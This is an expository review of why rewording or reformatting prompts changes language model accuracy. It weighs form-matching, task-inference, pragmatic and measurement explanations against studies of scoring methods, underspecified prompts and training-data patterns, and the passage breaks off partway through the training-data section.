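# Why wording changes what language models do: surface matching, task inference and pragmatics as explanations of prompt brittleness

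## What prompt brittleness is and the explanations on offer

A language model shows prompt brittleness when its answers or accuracy change a great deal after someone rewords or reformats a prompt without meaning to change what it asks. Researchers more often use the term prompt sensitivity, which Liu and Chu (2026) define in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* as the degree to which a model's output depends on the exact wording of the input. This matters when comparing models by their test scores, because a score may depend as much on how the tester formatted the prompt as on the model.

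*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports a task on which a model's accuracy was 4.3% with two colons in the prompt and 82.6% without them. The model had to read a short passage and say whether the stereotype in it concerned gender, profession, race or religion. The prompt put "passage" and the text on one line and "answer" on the next, and the two versions differed only in whether a colon followed each label, which a person would hardly notice. Random guessing among the four answers would be right about a quarter of the time, so 4.3% is too low to come from confusion alone. The colons probably tilted the model towards an answer that is seldom correct.

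Those figures come from comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the permitted answers. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked the text that the model wrote, the order flipped, and the model scored 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without. The example raises the questions of why a colon should matter at all and why its effect should depend on the scoring method.

### How a prompt works

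A language model is a program that continues text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of documents. A model with only this training is called a base model. It processes a question like any other text to continue, and the question's colons and line breaks are tokens just as its words are.

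Base models can nonetheless do tasks nobody trained them for. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". Nothing in the prompt names the task, and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means doing a task from instructions or worked examples in the prompt. The sentences about Einstein and Gandhi are demonstrations, which are inputs paired with their outputs.

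Test prompts usually have more structure. An example from Sclar and colleagues opens with an instruction to say which of two words came first in a sentence. A demonstration follows, which gives the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps", the choices (A) fox and (B) brown, and the answer B. The real question then gives the sentence "Over the lazy dog" and the choices (A) lazy and (B) dog, and the prompt ends where the answer should go. The correct output, A, is the gold label. The possible outputs, A and B, form the label space. The template is whatever stays the same from question to question, such as the words "OPTIONS" and "ANSWER", the brackets and the line breaks. Replacing A and B with I and II throughout would change the template and apparently nothing else.

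Templates affect a model more than their routine wording suggests. Liu and Chu found that the choice of template typically changed the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, more than the choice of question did.

Most people now use instruction-tuned models, which have had further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Brittleness is more surprising in these models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that instruction-tuning datasets contain many tasks in many different templates, so the training is partly meant to make models tolerate varied wording.

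### The format study of 2023

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) groups the ways researchers have provoked brittleness into formatting changes, simulated user errors (in characters, words or sentences), and paraphrase. Formatting changes are the clearest case because they leave the words unchanged, and the 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues became the classic demonstration.

They took 53 tasks from a public collection, 19 of them multiple-choice and 34 classification, and wrote a small grammar of plausible formats. The grammar allows changes to the mark between a field's name and its content, to the spacing between fields, to capital letters and to the numbering of options. The names of the fields stay put: "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but never "Text". The team also held the demonstrations and their order constant, since both can affect the answers. For each task they drew ten formats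 at random and computed the spread,

spread = (accuracy with the best format) − (accuracy with the worst format).

The models were three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and two versions of Falcon, all with public weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Across the open models and numbers of demonstrations tested, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The effect persisted with larger models, instruction tuning and extra demonstrations.

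A wider search, over 320 formats per task, found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 across the 53 tasks, with a maximum of 56. For a quarter of the tasks, the spread was 14.8 points or more. The same search on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 found a median of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. Sclar and colleagues scored the two models differently. GPT-3.5's full probabilities were not available, so they checked whether its written output began with the right answer. On the open models, this method gave wider spreads than comparing probabilities did, which makes GPT-3.5's smaller median more striking.

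The 76-point spread compares the best and worst formats, so it overstates the usual effect of a small formatting change. Such a spread can only grow as one tries more formats. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a format's accuracy from the average, is a better guide to what an ordinary user would see. For the smallest LLaMA-2, the median standard deviation across tasks was about 4 points over 500 formats. Sclar and colleagues also concede that people would rarely choose some of the formats, such as those with a double colon or a literal "<sep>" between fields, though they saw large spreads without these too.

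They also found that when one format beat another on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, it did so on the 13-billion-parameter version only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement between the other pairs of models they compared was 56% and 61%. This counts against explanations in which a format is good or bad in itself, whether because it is common on the web or because it reads more clearly. It does not rule them out, since many pairs of formats differ so little in accuracy that their order is close to random.

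All these models are now old, and recent results are mixed on whether current ones are still brittle. In *PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark of pragmatic inference, accuracy pooled over eight models differed by only 0.26 points across three plain wordings, but prompts that asked for reasoning were more sensitive to wording.

### Four accounts

The form-matching account starts from the fact that a model trained to predict text will learn any regularity that helps. Surface patterns help a good deal, because people who write about the same subject or set the same kind of task tend to reuse phrases, layouts and sentence shapes. Training does nothing to discourage reliance on a pattern as long as it occurs with the same meaning. The account therefore predicts that accuracy should fall when a rewording keeps the meaning but loses the pattern, and that a model should still give its usual answer when a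 prompt keeps the pattern but loses the meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) illustrate the second prediction with a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. They then trained models from the open OLMo 2 family on sentences in which each subject had its own grammatical pattern. Substituting words of opposite meaning left accuracy at 0.90 or higher, almost as good as with the original wording. Random words in the same pattern cut it to between 0.13 and 0.24, so the models were using more than sentence shape even in a setting built to encourage reliance on it. The account's great attraction is that it easily explains why changing a colon can change the answer, since a different token makes a different pattern.

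On the task-inference account, a model's sensitivity to wording is a by-product of something useful. A prompt poses some task, but the model never observes that task directly. It is latent, and the model has to infer it from the text. Xie and colleagues describe the resulting prediction as an average over the possible tasks, which for a finite list of tasks reads

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt),

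where the sum runs over the tasks and the last factor is the weight that each one deserves in the light of the prompt. "Albert Einstein was German" might come from a list of nationalities or, at a stretch, of mother tongues. "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" fits only the nationalities, so the weight shifts. The inputs are evidence as well as the labels, since a run of famous names already suggests biography. Layout can be evidence in the same way, if some layouts are commoner with some tasks, and then a model that changes its answer after a change of layout is doing what a good statistician would do with the same data. The proof by Xie and colleagues in fact assumes that the mark between demonstrations is not much likelier under one task than under another, and real formats need not be so neutral. Others have since developed the idea in several directions, which the survey *The Mystery of In-Context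 Learning* (2023) reviews. The account has most room to work when the prompt consists of demonstrations. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) draws the contrast: demonstrations leave the task for the model to infer, whereas instructions state it. Plenty of instructions, however, are underspecified, leaving open what to do or what form the answer should take.

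Pragmatics is the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words, and on the pragmatic account, many supposedly equivalent prompts convey different things in this way. People have reasons for choosing one phrasing over another, and a competent listener picks up on them. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, report accuracy gaps of up to 64 points on questions with the same logical content, and identify how a negation is written as one cause. But they also note that a question beginning "Is it not probable that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, so a model that says yes to it more readily may be responding as an English speaker would. The Paris example has a similar weakness. Shaib and colleagues count "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" as a paraphrase of "Where is Paris located?",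 with "France" as the right answer to both, though a person might reasonably answer the paraphrase with directions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, describe such differences in terms of the frame a prompt sets for judging the input, the information it makes salient and the kind of problem it suggests. They gave models the same pairs of sentences with prompts that stressed agreement, contradiction or missing information, and the models' judgements of the pairs changed. Because those prompts were designed to differ in emphasis, the experiment is evidence that models respond to emphasis, but it doesn't show that the paraphrases in ordinary benchmarks differ in emphasis too. A missing colon, for its part, seems unlikely to tell a reader anything about the writer's purpose.

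According to the measurement account, the fault lies in the test rather than the model. A scoring program that expects the letter B will mark "brown" wrong even if option B is brown, so a template that encourages full sentences will seem to make the model less able when it has only made the answers longer. Hua and colleagues support this account with tests of seven instruction-tuned models. For one of them, Google's Gemma 2, accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 templates when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a second language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. A prompt that doesn't specify the form of the answer can do similar damage, because the form may then vary and the scorer marks unexpected forms wrong. The format study by Sclar and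 colleagues also supports this view. When they scored the written output, accuracy rose and fell with the share of outputs that matched any permitted option, right or wrong, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.96 depending on the model. In many of the failures, then, the model did not give an answer that the scorer could recognise. Whether measurement also explains the remaining failures is disputed. The spreads persisted when Sclar and colleagues compared probabilities, a method that guarantees the model "chooses" a permitted option. Defenders of the models can reply that this proves little, because a model can give a low probability to the bare letter B and still write out the right answer when allowed to respond freely.

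### Where the predictions differ

Each account can explain the case of the colons after the fact, so it is not evidence for one account over the others. Tests where the accounts imply different results are more useful.

| Test | Form-matching | Task inference | Pragmatic | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words in a familiar sentence pattern | The model gives the pattern's usual answer | The usual answer survives only if no other task explains the prompt better | A sensible reader queries the prompt, or repairs it if it looks like a slip | No prediction about the model; the score means little if no answer is right |
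| Clear but rare wording | Accuracy falls, and falls further as the wording gets rarer | Little loss, provided the wording still points to one task | Little loss, unless the odd phrasing hints at a special purpose | Answers stay right but may change form; fair scoring removes the loss |
| More demonstrations | Gains if they make the prompt look more familiar; an awkward format stays awkward | Effects of wording shrink as evidence about the task builds up | Effects shrink where the demonstrations settle what the speaker wants | Effects shrink, because the demonstrations display the form that the scorer expects |
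| Wrong labels in the demonstrations | Little harm while layout and label space stay the same | Little harm from a few; many consistent errors point to a different task | A reader may see mistakes or a deliberate new rule, and act on either | A model that copies the demonstrated rule loses marks against the gold labels |
| People given the same wording | People hold steady where models shift | People shift only if they have similar expectations about tasks | People shift in the same direction as models | People's free answers also look erratic under rigid scoring |

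The rows on rare wording and human readers best distinguish the accounts. If a model fails on an unusual but clear sentence that people answer without difficulty, its failure is hard to defend on pragmatic grounds. But it is also hard to call a change in the model's answers a defect if people's answers change in the same way.

Task inference is the hardest of the four explanations to make precise. Unlike form-matching, it implies that a phrase's rarity alone should do no harm, because what matters is whether the phrase is less probable under one task than under another. But almost any effect of format can be explained as evidence about the task if researchers choose the competing tasks after seeing the results. The account is testable only if its defenders specify in advance which tasks the model might infer and how probable the prompt would be under each.

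Task inference and measurement would both lead us to expect a smaller spread with more demonstrations. In the format study, however, the large LLaMA-2 had a spread of at least 29.2 points on a quarter of the tasks with one demonstration, and at least 31.0 with five. This appears to count against both explanations, but all five demonstrations repeated the template under test. Each one therefore added both evidence about the task and another copy of whatever was interfering with the model's performance, and the design cannot separate these influences.

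More than one of these explanations may be right. They may apply to different changes. Form-matching might explain the effect of a missing colon, pragmatics the effect of "Is it not probable that…?", and measurement the effect of a template that elicits full sentences. They may also apply to the same change. An unfamiliar layout could make the model more likely to infer the wrong task and also to phrase its answer in a way that the scoring program doesn't recognize, and both would lower measured accuracy. Form-matching and task inference may not even be competing explanations, because a surface pattern that reliably accompanies a task is statistical evidence for that task.

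## Measurement studies: how much brittleness remains under better scoring and fuller prompts

The measurement account is worth testing first because, if it is right, the other accounts may have little left to explain. Hua and colleagues kept the prompts and changed the scoring. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) kept the usual scoring and wrote fuller prompts. Each change removed much of the brittleness on some benchmarks, but neither removed all of it.

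### Two ways to score an answer

Many benchmark programs compare the probabilities a model gives each permitted label as the next token, and count the most probable label as its answer, instead of having the model write a response. Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model would write "The answer is B" if it generated text. The word "The" might have a probability of 0.95, leaving A, B, C and D to share a small part of the rest. If A is the most probable of the four, the program marks the model wrong.

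The main alternative is string matching, in which the model writes freely and a program searches the text for a label. Pecher and colleagues, who used both methods, credited a written answer only if exactly one of the permitted labels appeared in it. Under that rule, a model gets no credit for calling a film review "favourable" or for writing "positive rather than negative".

### Letting a model do the marking

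Hua and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase the original prompts into 12 templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the way of asking for a response. They also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each response matched the correct answer, given the question.

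The collapse in Gemma 2's standard deviation mentioned earlier came on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, where the ranking of the models became steadier too. For each pair of templates, Hua and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1)),

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's rank under one template and its rank under the other. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. On ARC-Challenge the average over all pairs of templates rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 with the judge. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that most pairs of templates put the models in exactly the same order.

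| Benchmark | Rank correlation, label probabilities | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates (Gemma 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The correlations in the table are for the four open models. Their ranking on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, still depended a good deal on the template. Adding the three proprietary models raises the correlation to 0.90, but probably because the gaps between strong and weak models are larger than the effect of any template.

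The mathematics benchmark MATH provides some of the best support for the measurement account. Its conventional scoring program simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and the rank correlation was 0.96, the same as with the language-model judge. A program can therefore score well without a language model if it can recognise a right answer in different forms.

The judge is also a language model and may itself be brittle. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini two equivalent judging prompts. GPT-4o-mini reached the same majority verdict under both prompts on only eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on only seven. But those judges had to say which response they preferred, a much less constrained task than comparing a response with a known answer. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the results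 for most models hardly changed.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark a sample of the answers. For each benchmark, they took 50 questions, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and counted the questions on which every answer got the same verdict, right or wrong. The verdict was the same for only 73% of the questions overall and 52% on GPQA Diamond, though they present the results as evidence that templates matter little. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's average accuracy barely moved, the verdict changed at least once on seven of the 50 questions.

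A new template can change a model's answers without changing its average score, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. This may not matter to someone comparing two models, but it does to a person with one question, who may get a right answer with one wording and a wrong answer with another.

The 73% is an imperfect guide to consistency because a single deviation in 12 breaks unanimity, so a model could fall short of it on many questions and still be fairly consistent. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 across the whole sample. The lowest rate of unanimity also came on the hardest of the multiple-choice sets, where Gemma 2 was presumably often guessing, and almost any change to a prompt can alter a guess. However, the count misses some changes, since a model that gives a different wrong answer under every template is marked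 wrong each time.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measured this pattern directly in four open models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, meaning that a phrasing helped with some questions and hurt with others. The share exceeded 70% on two of the test sets, ANLI and WiC. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every question. Task inference, at least in its simplest form, does not easily explain this, because a template that pointed to the wrong task should hurt most questions alike. Form-matching explains it more easily, as the words of a template may combine with the words of a particular question into a pattern the model has seen before. Near-ties between answers would also produce an interaction, even if none of the accounts applied.

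### Prompts that leave the task open

Pecher and colleagues argue that many studies found brittleness because they used underspecified prompts. A prompt in the style that became common after the 2020 GPT-3 paper may contain only a review and the word "Sentiment:". They compared ten such minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts, which stated the task and listed the permitted labels. The datasets were SST2 (reviews, positive or negative), AG News (news stories on four topics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions with four options). The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion parameters), LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) and LLaMA-2 (13 billion).

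The base version of LLaMA-3.1 showed the clearest improvement. On MMLU, with probability scoring, its mean accuracy rose from 43.6% under minimal prompts to 57.0% under instruction prompts, and the standard deviation fell from 14.39 points to 0.6. Most of the deviation under minimal prompts came from a gap between two groups of prompts. Those that gave the labels an above-average probability had a mean accuracy of 52.7%, while the rest averaged 22.4%, slightly worse than guessing.

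Minimal prompts often gave the labels probabilities of only 0.00001 to 0.001, so the scoring program was choosing among answers the model was very unlikely to give. Even these small probabilities contained a good deal of information about the right answer, so Pecher and colleagues go too far in calling such choices more or less random. On AG News, the same model gave the labels average probabilities below 0.0003 under minimal prompts, yet accuracy was still around 70%, where guessing would give 25%.

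AG News is also the main exception to the benefit of instructions. All three base models were less accurate there with instruction prompts than with minimal ones, and LLaMA-2 fell from 60.5% to 49.4%. The base LLaMA-3.2 also did worse with instructions on SST2, where its accuracy fell by five points and the standard deviation rose from 5.1 to 11.9. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset and the weaker models. Another possibility, based on form-matching, is that base models have had less practice with instructions than with bare labelled text. Consistent with this, the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 did better on AG News with instruction prompts (70.4%) than with minimal ones (61.6%).

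A low standard deviation can result from consistently poor performance. When LLaMA-3.1 had to write its answers on SST2, the base model scored 4.1% with minimal prompts and 72.7% with instruction prompts, while the standard deviation rose from 3.6 points to 21.3. Scores varied less with the minimal prompts only because nearly all of those prompts failed. The model often wrote more about the film when the scoring required a label.

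Adding two demonstrations for each label also helped. Under minimal prompts, they raised the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1's accuracy on MMLU from 51.2% to 66.7% and cut the deviation from 20.7 points to 2.4. The accuracy of the base model's written answers on AG News rose from 3.5% to 74.3%. The task inference and measurement explanations both predict these improvements, but neither predicts that demonstrations would cut the base LLaMA-3.2's accuracy on SST2 under minimal prompts from 82.6% to 56.6%.

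With instruction prompts on SST2 and AG News, demonstrations changed almost nothing, and LLaMA-3.1's average label probabilities stayed within 0.001 of their earlier values. Four or eight demonstrations would normally change the probabilities more than that, so those prompts may not have contained the demonstrations. The results for minimal prompts and for MMLU do not have this problem.

Pecher and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct label from the model's internal activity, at each layer (a stage of computation between input and output). For most combinations of model and dataset, the probes did well in the middle layers whichever kind of prompt the model had received. Their accuracy peaked around layer 20, then fell towards chance in the last layers. For LLaMA-2, accuracy fell much earlier, and its probes never did much better than chance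 on MMLU.

This supports the view that underspecified prompts mostly interfere with the output and leave the model's processing of the text intact. However, a probe learns from gold labels, so it can find information that the model would not use. A review's sentiment might be easy to read off the middle layers even if the model hadn't identified sentiment classification as the task. MMLU is a stricter test because the model has to work out the answer. There, LLaMA-3.1's middle layers were noticeably more informative under instruction prompts, so wording seems to have affected more than the output.

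Three of the accounts can explain these results, because an instruction narrows down the task, tells a reader what the writer wants and specifies the form of the answer. The instruction prompts did all three at once, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered. It would have been useful to test prompts that listed the labels without describing the task, or described the task without listing the labels.

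### Fuller prompts do not always help

If underspecification causes brittleness, a natural remedy is to specify everything. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this on three tasks that companies give language models: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They listed 20 plausible requirements for each task, such as warning travellers about the weather, and wrote prompts that each included ten of them. Programs and model judges checked the responses against all 20.

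In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for those that applied only in certain conditions. The rate at which the models met a requirement also varied more across prompts when it was left unstated, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than double the figure when it was stated. Model updates could change these rates too. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

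Stating a requirement therefore makes behaviour steadier, but this helps less as the list grows. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models overlooked others. Yang and colleagues used a search procedure to choose which requirements to leave out, which improved results by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

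Prompts that state different requirements differ in meaning, so most of this variation is not prompt brittleness in the strict sense. It fits the pragmatic account fairly well, because when a prompt doesn't mention the weather, a response can reasonably include it or leave it out. The failures with long lists are different, because the requirements are clear and the model misses some of them.

Code offers a cleaner test because a program either passes its tests or fails. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two sets of programming problems. HumanEval describes each problem in a short comment, while LiveCodeBench supplies a full description, constraints, sample inputs and outputs, and explanations. Removing one constraint lowered the share of problems solved by 11.8 points on HumanEval and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench.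 Replacing precise words with vaguer ones lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. The most likely reason for the difference is that the examples in LiveCodeBench often reveal the missing information. Task inference and pragmatics both predict this, whereas a model that depended on the exact form of a description should have done noticeably worse on both benchmarks.

The net effect on LiveCodeBench was again small, but many individual results changed. When a constraint was removed, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 problems that it had solved before and solved 54 that it had failed. Akli and colleagues examined such gains by hand and concluded that the original wording had often led the model to recall the wrong solution. One problem, about the shortest route through a set of cities, gave a limit on road lengths alongside a warning about overflow. The model used the longest single road where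 it needed the longest path, which is the kind of error that form-matching predicts. Without the limit, it wrote a correct program.

But explanations are easy to find after the fact, and the overall numbers are less convincing than the example. Akli and colleagues treat improvement in more than one model as a sign that something in a problem's original wording was misleading. After a constraint was removed, each model improved on an average of 29 of the 1,055 problems. If those improvements had fallen at random, about 30 problems would have improved in two or more models, and the study found 27. Misleading cues may well explain particular cases, but most of the gains could equally come from problems near the limit of a model's ability, where any edit might change the result.

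### Separating intent from wording

Accuracy says little about open-ended requests, for which many answers are reasonable. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, proposed a method that doesn't need a gold label. They treat the user's purpose as latent, as the task-inference account does with the task, and divide the variance of a model's numerical answers into three parts:

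total variance = variance between purposes + variance between wordings of one purpose + variance between repeated answers to one wording.

The middle term is the share of the total due to wording, and all the shares sum to one. If a model always responded to what its users meant, purpose would account for a large share and wording for almost none.

Kunievsky and Evans reworded each English question by having GPT-4o-mini translate it through two other languages and back, then check that the meaning had survived. They kept the 50 most varied versions of each question, put three quantities into each version, and collected 50 answers to every resulting prompt. That made 7,500 answers for each of 15 questions. The five models, from Meta and Google, had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

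Differences between repeated answers to the same wording accounted for the largest share of the variance. So when a model answers two paraphrases differently, the wording may not be the cause, and researchers can't tell if they run each version only once. The 70-billion-parameter model generally had the largest share of variance due to purpose, but it was also slightly more sensitive to wording than the smaller models.

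One question asked how many trucks a given number of moving boxes would need. For the 8-billion-parameter model, wording accounted for only about 0.4% of the variance, but changing the number of boxes hardly affected its answer either. The larger model's answer changed with both. Consistency across paraphrases is therefore a poor goal on its own, since a model can achieve it by ignoring the prompt. The shares of variance also depend on which quantities the researchers chose. If they had picked quantities further apart, purpose would have explained more of the variance with no change in the model.

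### How brittle current models are

Small open models remain very brittle by conventional measures. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with several methods intended to fix this. On tasks outside the training set, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40–57% of performance, whatever the method. Their main score, Rouge-L, measures the overlap between a response and a reference text, so Hua and colleagues would object that some of the gap is due to correct answers in unexpected forms.

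Prompt wording can have almost no effect on stronger models, at least on clearly posed questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models (models that write out a chain of thought before answering) 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked only for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert and follow a set method, and a third required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 stayed between 97.8% and 98.0%. Statistical tests confirmed that the differences for these two models were smaller than two points.

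The scores here are so high that the stable average can hide few changes in individual answers. GPT-5's error rates under the three prompts add up to 4%, so it must have answered at least 96% of the questions correctly under all three. The two smallest models, which scored between 56% and 64%, also showed no significant effect of the prompt, but their results varied too much for Ku to establish that the prompts were equivalent.

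Highly capable models are not always this stable on other tasks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks when the prompt used a standard format with demonstrations, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. On one of the tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 92.9% with a simpler prompt that had no demonstrations. It could clearly do that task, and the demonstrations did not help even though they gave extra evidence about what the task was.

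Typing errors also still reduce accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in a tenth of the words in a prompt, replacing it with a neighbouring key. Averaged over four benchmarks, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 9.3 points with reasoning turned off and by 14.7 points with it on. Inserting fillers such as "um" hardly affected the open models in the same study. The difference between typos and fillers favours form-matching, because a misspelling breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a filler leaves the other words intact. This evidence is weaker because some typos can change a prompt's meaning. In arithmetic problems, where the open models lost the most accuracy, failures centred on numbers, and a mistyped digit can change the question. The study also tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 examples from each benchmark, so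 the difference between its two modes is uncertain.

Other comparisons of reasoning with quick answers found mixed effects on sensitivity to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score how well a recorded sequence of actions carries out an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. Larger models tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), models had to say which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. Grok's readings under two different prompts matched 42% of the time without reasoning and 100% with it, while Gemini's matched 75% of the time without reasoning and 50% with it. Claude's readings matched with or without reasoning. But when different people gave Grok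 identical prompts without reasoning, its readings matched only half the time, so much of its apparent sensitivity to wording may have been randomness.

### Facts and opinions

Researchers also use language models to answer surveys, either to study the models' values or to stand in for human respondents. These questions have no right answer to hold a response in place. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared them with factual questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question and type of change, they calculated

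consistency = (number of versions that produced the most common answer) / (number of versions).

The average was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions, but the gap depended heavily on the kind of change. Replacing words with near-synonyms produced the smallest gap (0.938 for facts and 0.933 for opinions), followed by paraphrasing the instruction (0.938 and 0.888), changing the format (0.873 and 0.743) and reordering the options (0.485 and 0.328).

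A consistency of 0.485 is surprisingly low for factual questions. A model that chose the right option 80% of the time in every order would have a consistency of at least 0.8. If the scoring compared the letters of the chosen options rather than their content, a model that still chose the right answer after it moved would have looked inconsistent. The comparison between facts and opinions is more reliable for changes other than reordering the options.

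Kamal and colleagues suggest that when a question leaves open how to respond, a model may treat the wording, labels and order of options as clues. On the task-inference or pragmatic account, that would be a reasonable use of evidence. This explanation is less convincing for changes that convey nothing to a reader. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters and told them to answer as one of five people. They also varied the wording of the person's description, the instruction and the questionnaire item, and the symbols for the options, such as 1–5 or I–V. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers more than paraphrasing the description or the item did. For many items, these supposedly neutral changes together explained more of the variation in answers than the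 choice of person did.

Schwager and colleagues read the answers from label probabilities, which they acknowledge can disagree with what a model would write, so their result is open to the same objection as the older studies of accuracy. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared four models' responses to 262 prompts about value-laden choices, such as whether to attend first to a painting or a dog left out in the rain, with their responses to paraphrases of those prompts, and found no statistically reliable shift. Judges had screened the paraphrases and discarded any that failed their checks. Careful rewording of an opinion question may therefore do little to the answer, even in models whose answers change with the labels or order of the options.

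## Training-data studies: do models match the form of text they were trained on?

Better scoring and fuller prompts leave some brittleness unexplained. According to the form-matching account, this remaining brittleness comes from patterns that models learn from their training text. Few developers publish that text, which makes the account hard to check, so researchers have trained models on their own sentences, traced odd behaviour back to public datasets, or used the probability a model assigns to a prompt to estimate how familiar the prompt is.

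### Grammatical patterns tied to topics

Shaib and colleagues give the account its most precise form. They study syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech and so differ from the prompt templates discussed so far. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and a past participle, and so does "When was Hamlet written?" If most questions with this structure in a model's training data were about geography, the model might learn to treat the structure itself as a sign of geography. Shaib and colleagues call a template τ spuriously predictive in a domain d, meaning a subject area, when

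P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ),

or in words, when the template is much more common in that domain than in the data as a whole.

For the OLMo 2 experiment mentioned earlier, Shaib and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or which genre a work belongs to, and gave each kind of fact, or domain, its own syntactic template. Sentences about countries, for example, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They kept the wording vague because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed the topic. They trained models of three sizes on 21,606 examples, then tested them on five versions of each sentence. They also tested pairs from one domain, such as a place and its country, in another domain's template.

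The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models, first with a pair's own template and then with a template from another domain. The examples are simpler than the test sentences.

| Version | Example | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
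| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the original wording, switching to another domain's template cut accuracy by 0.41 to 0.54, although the models could recall the facts with the usual template. The largest model lost as much accuracy as the smallest, and the base versions lost about as much as the instruction-tuned ones.

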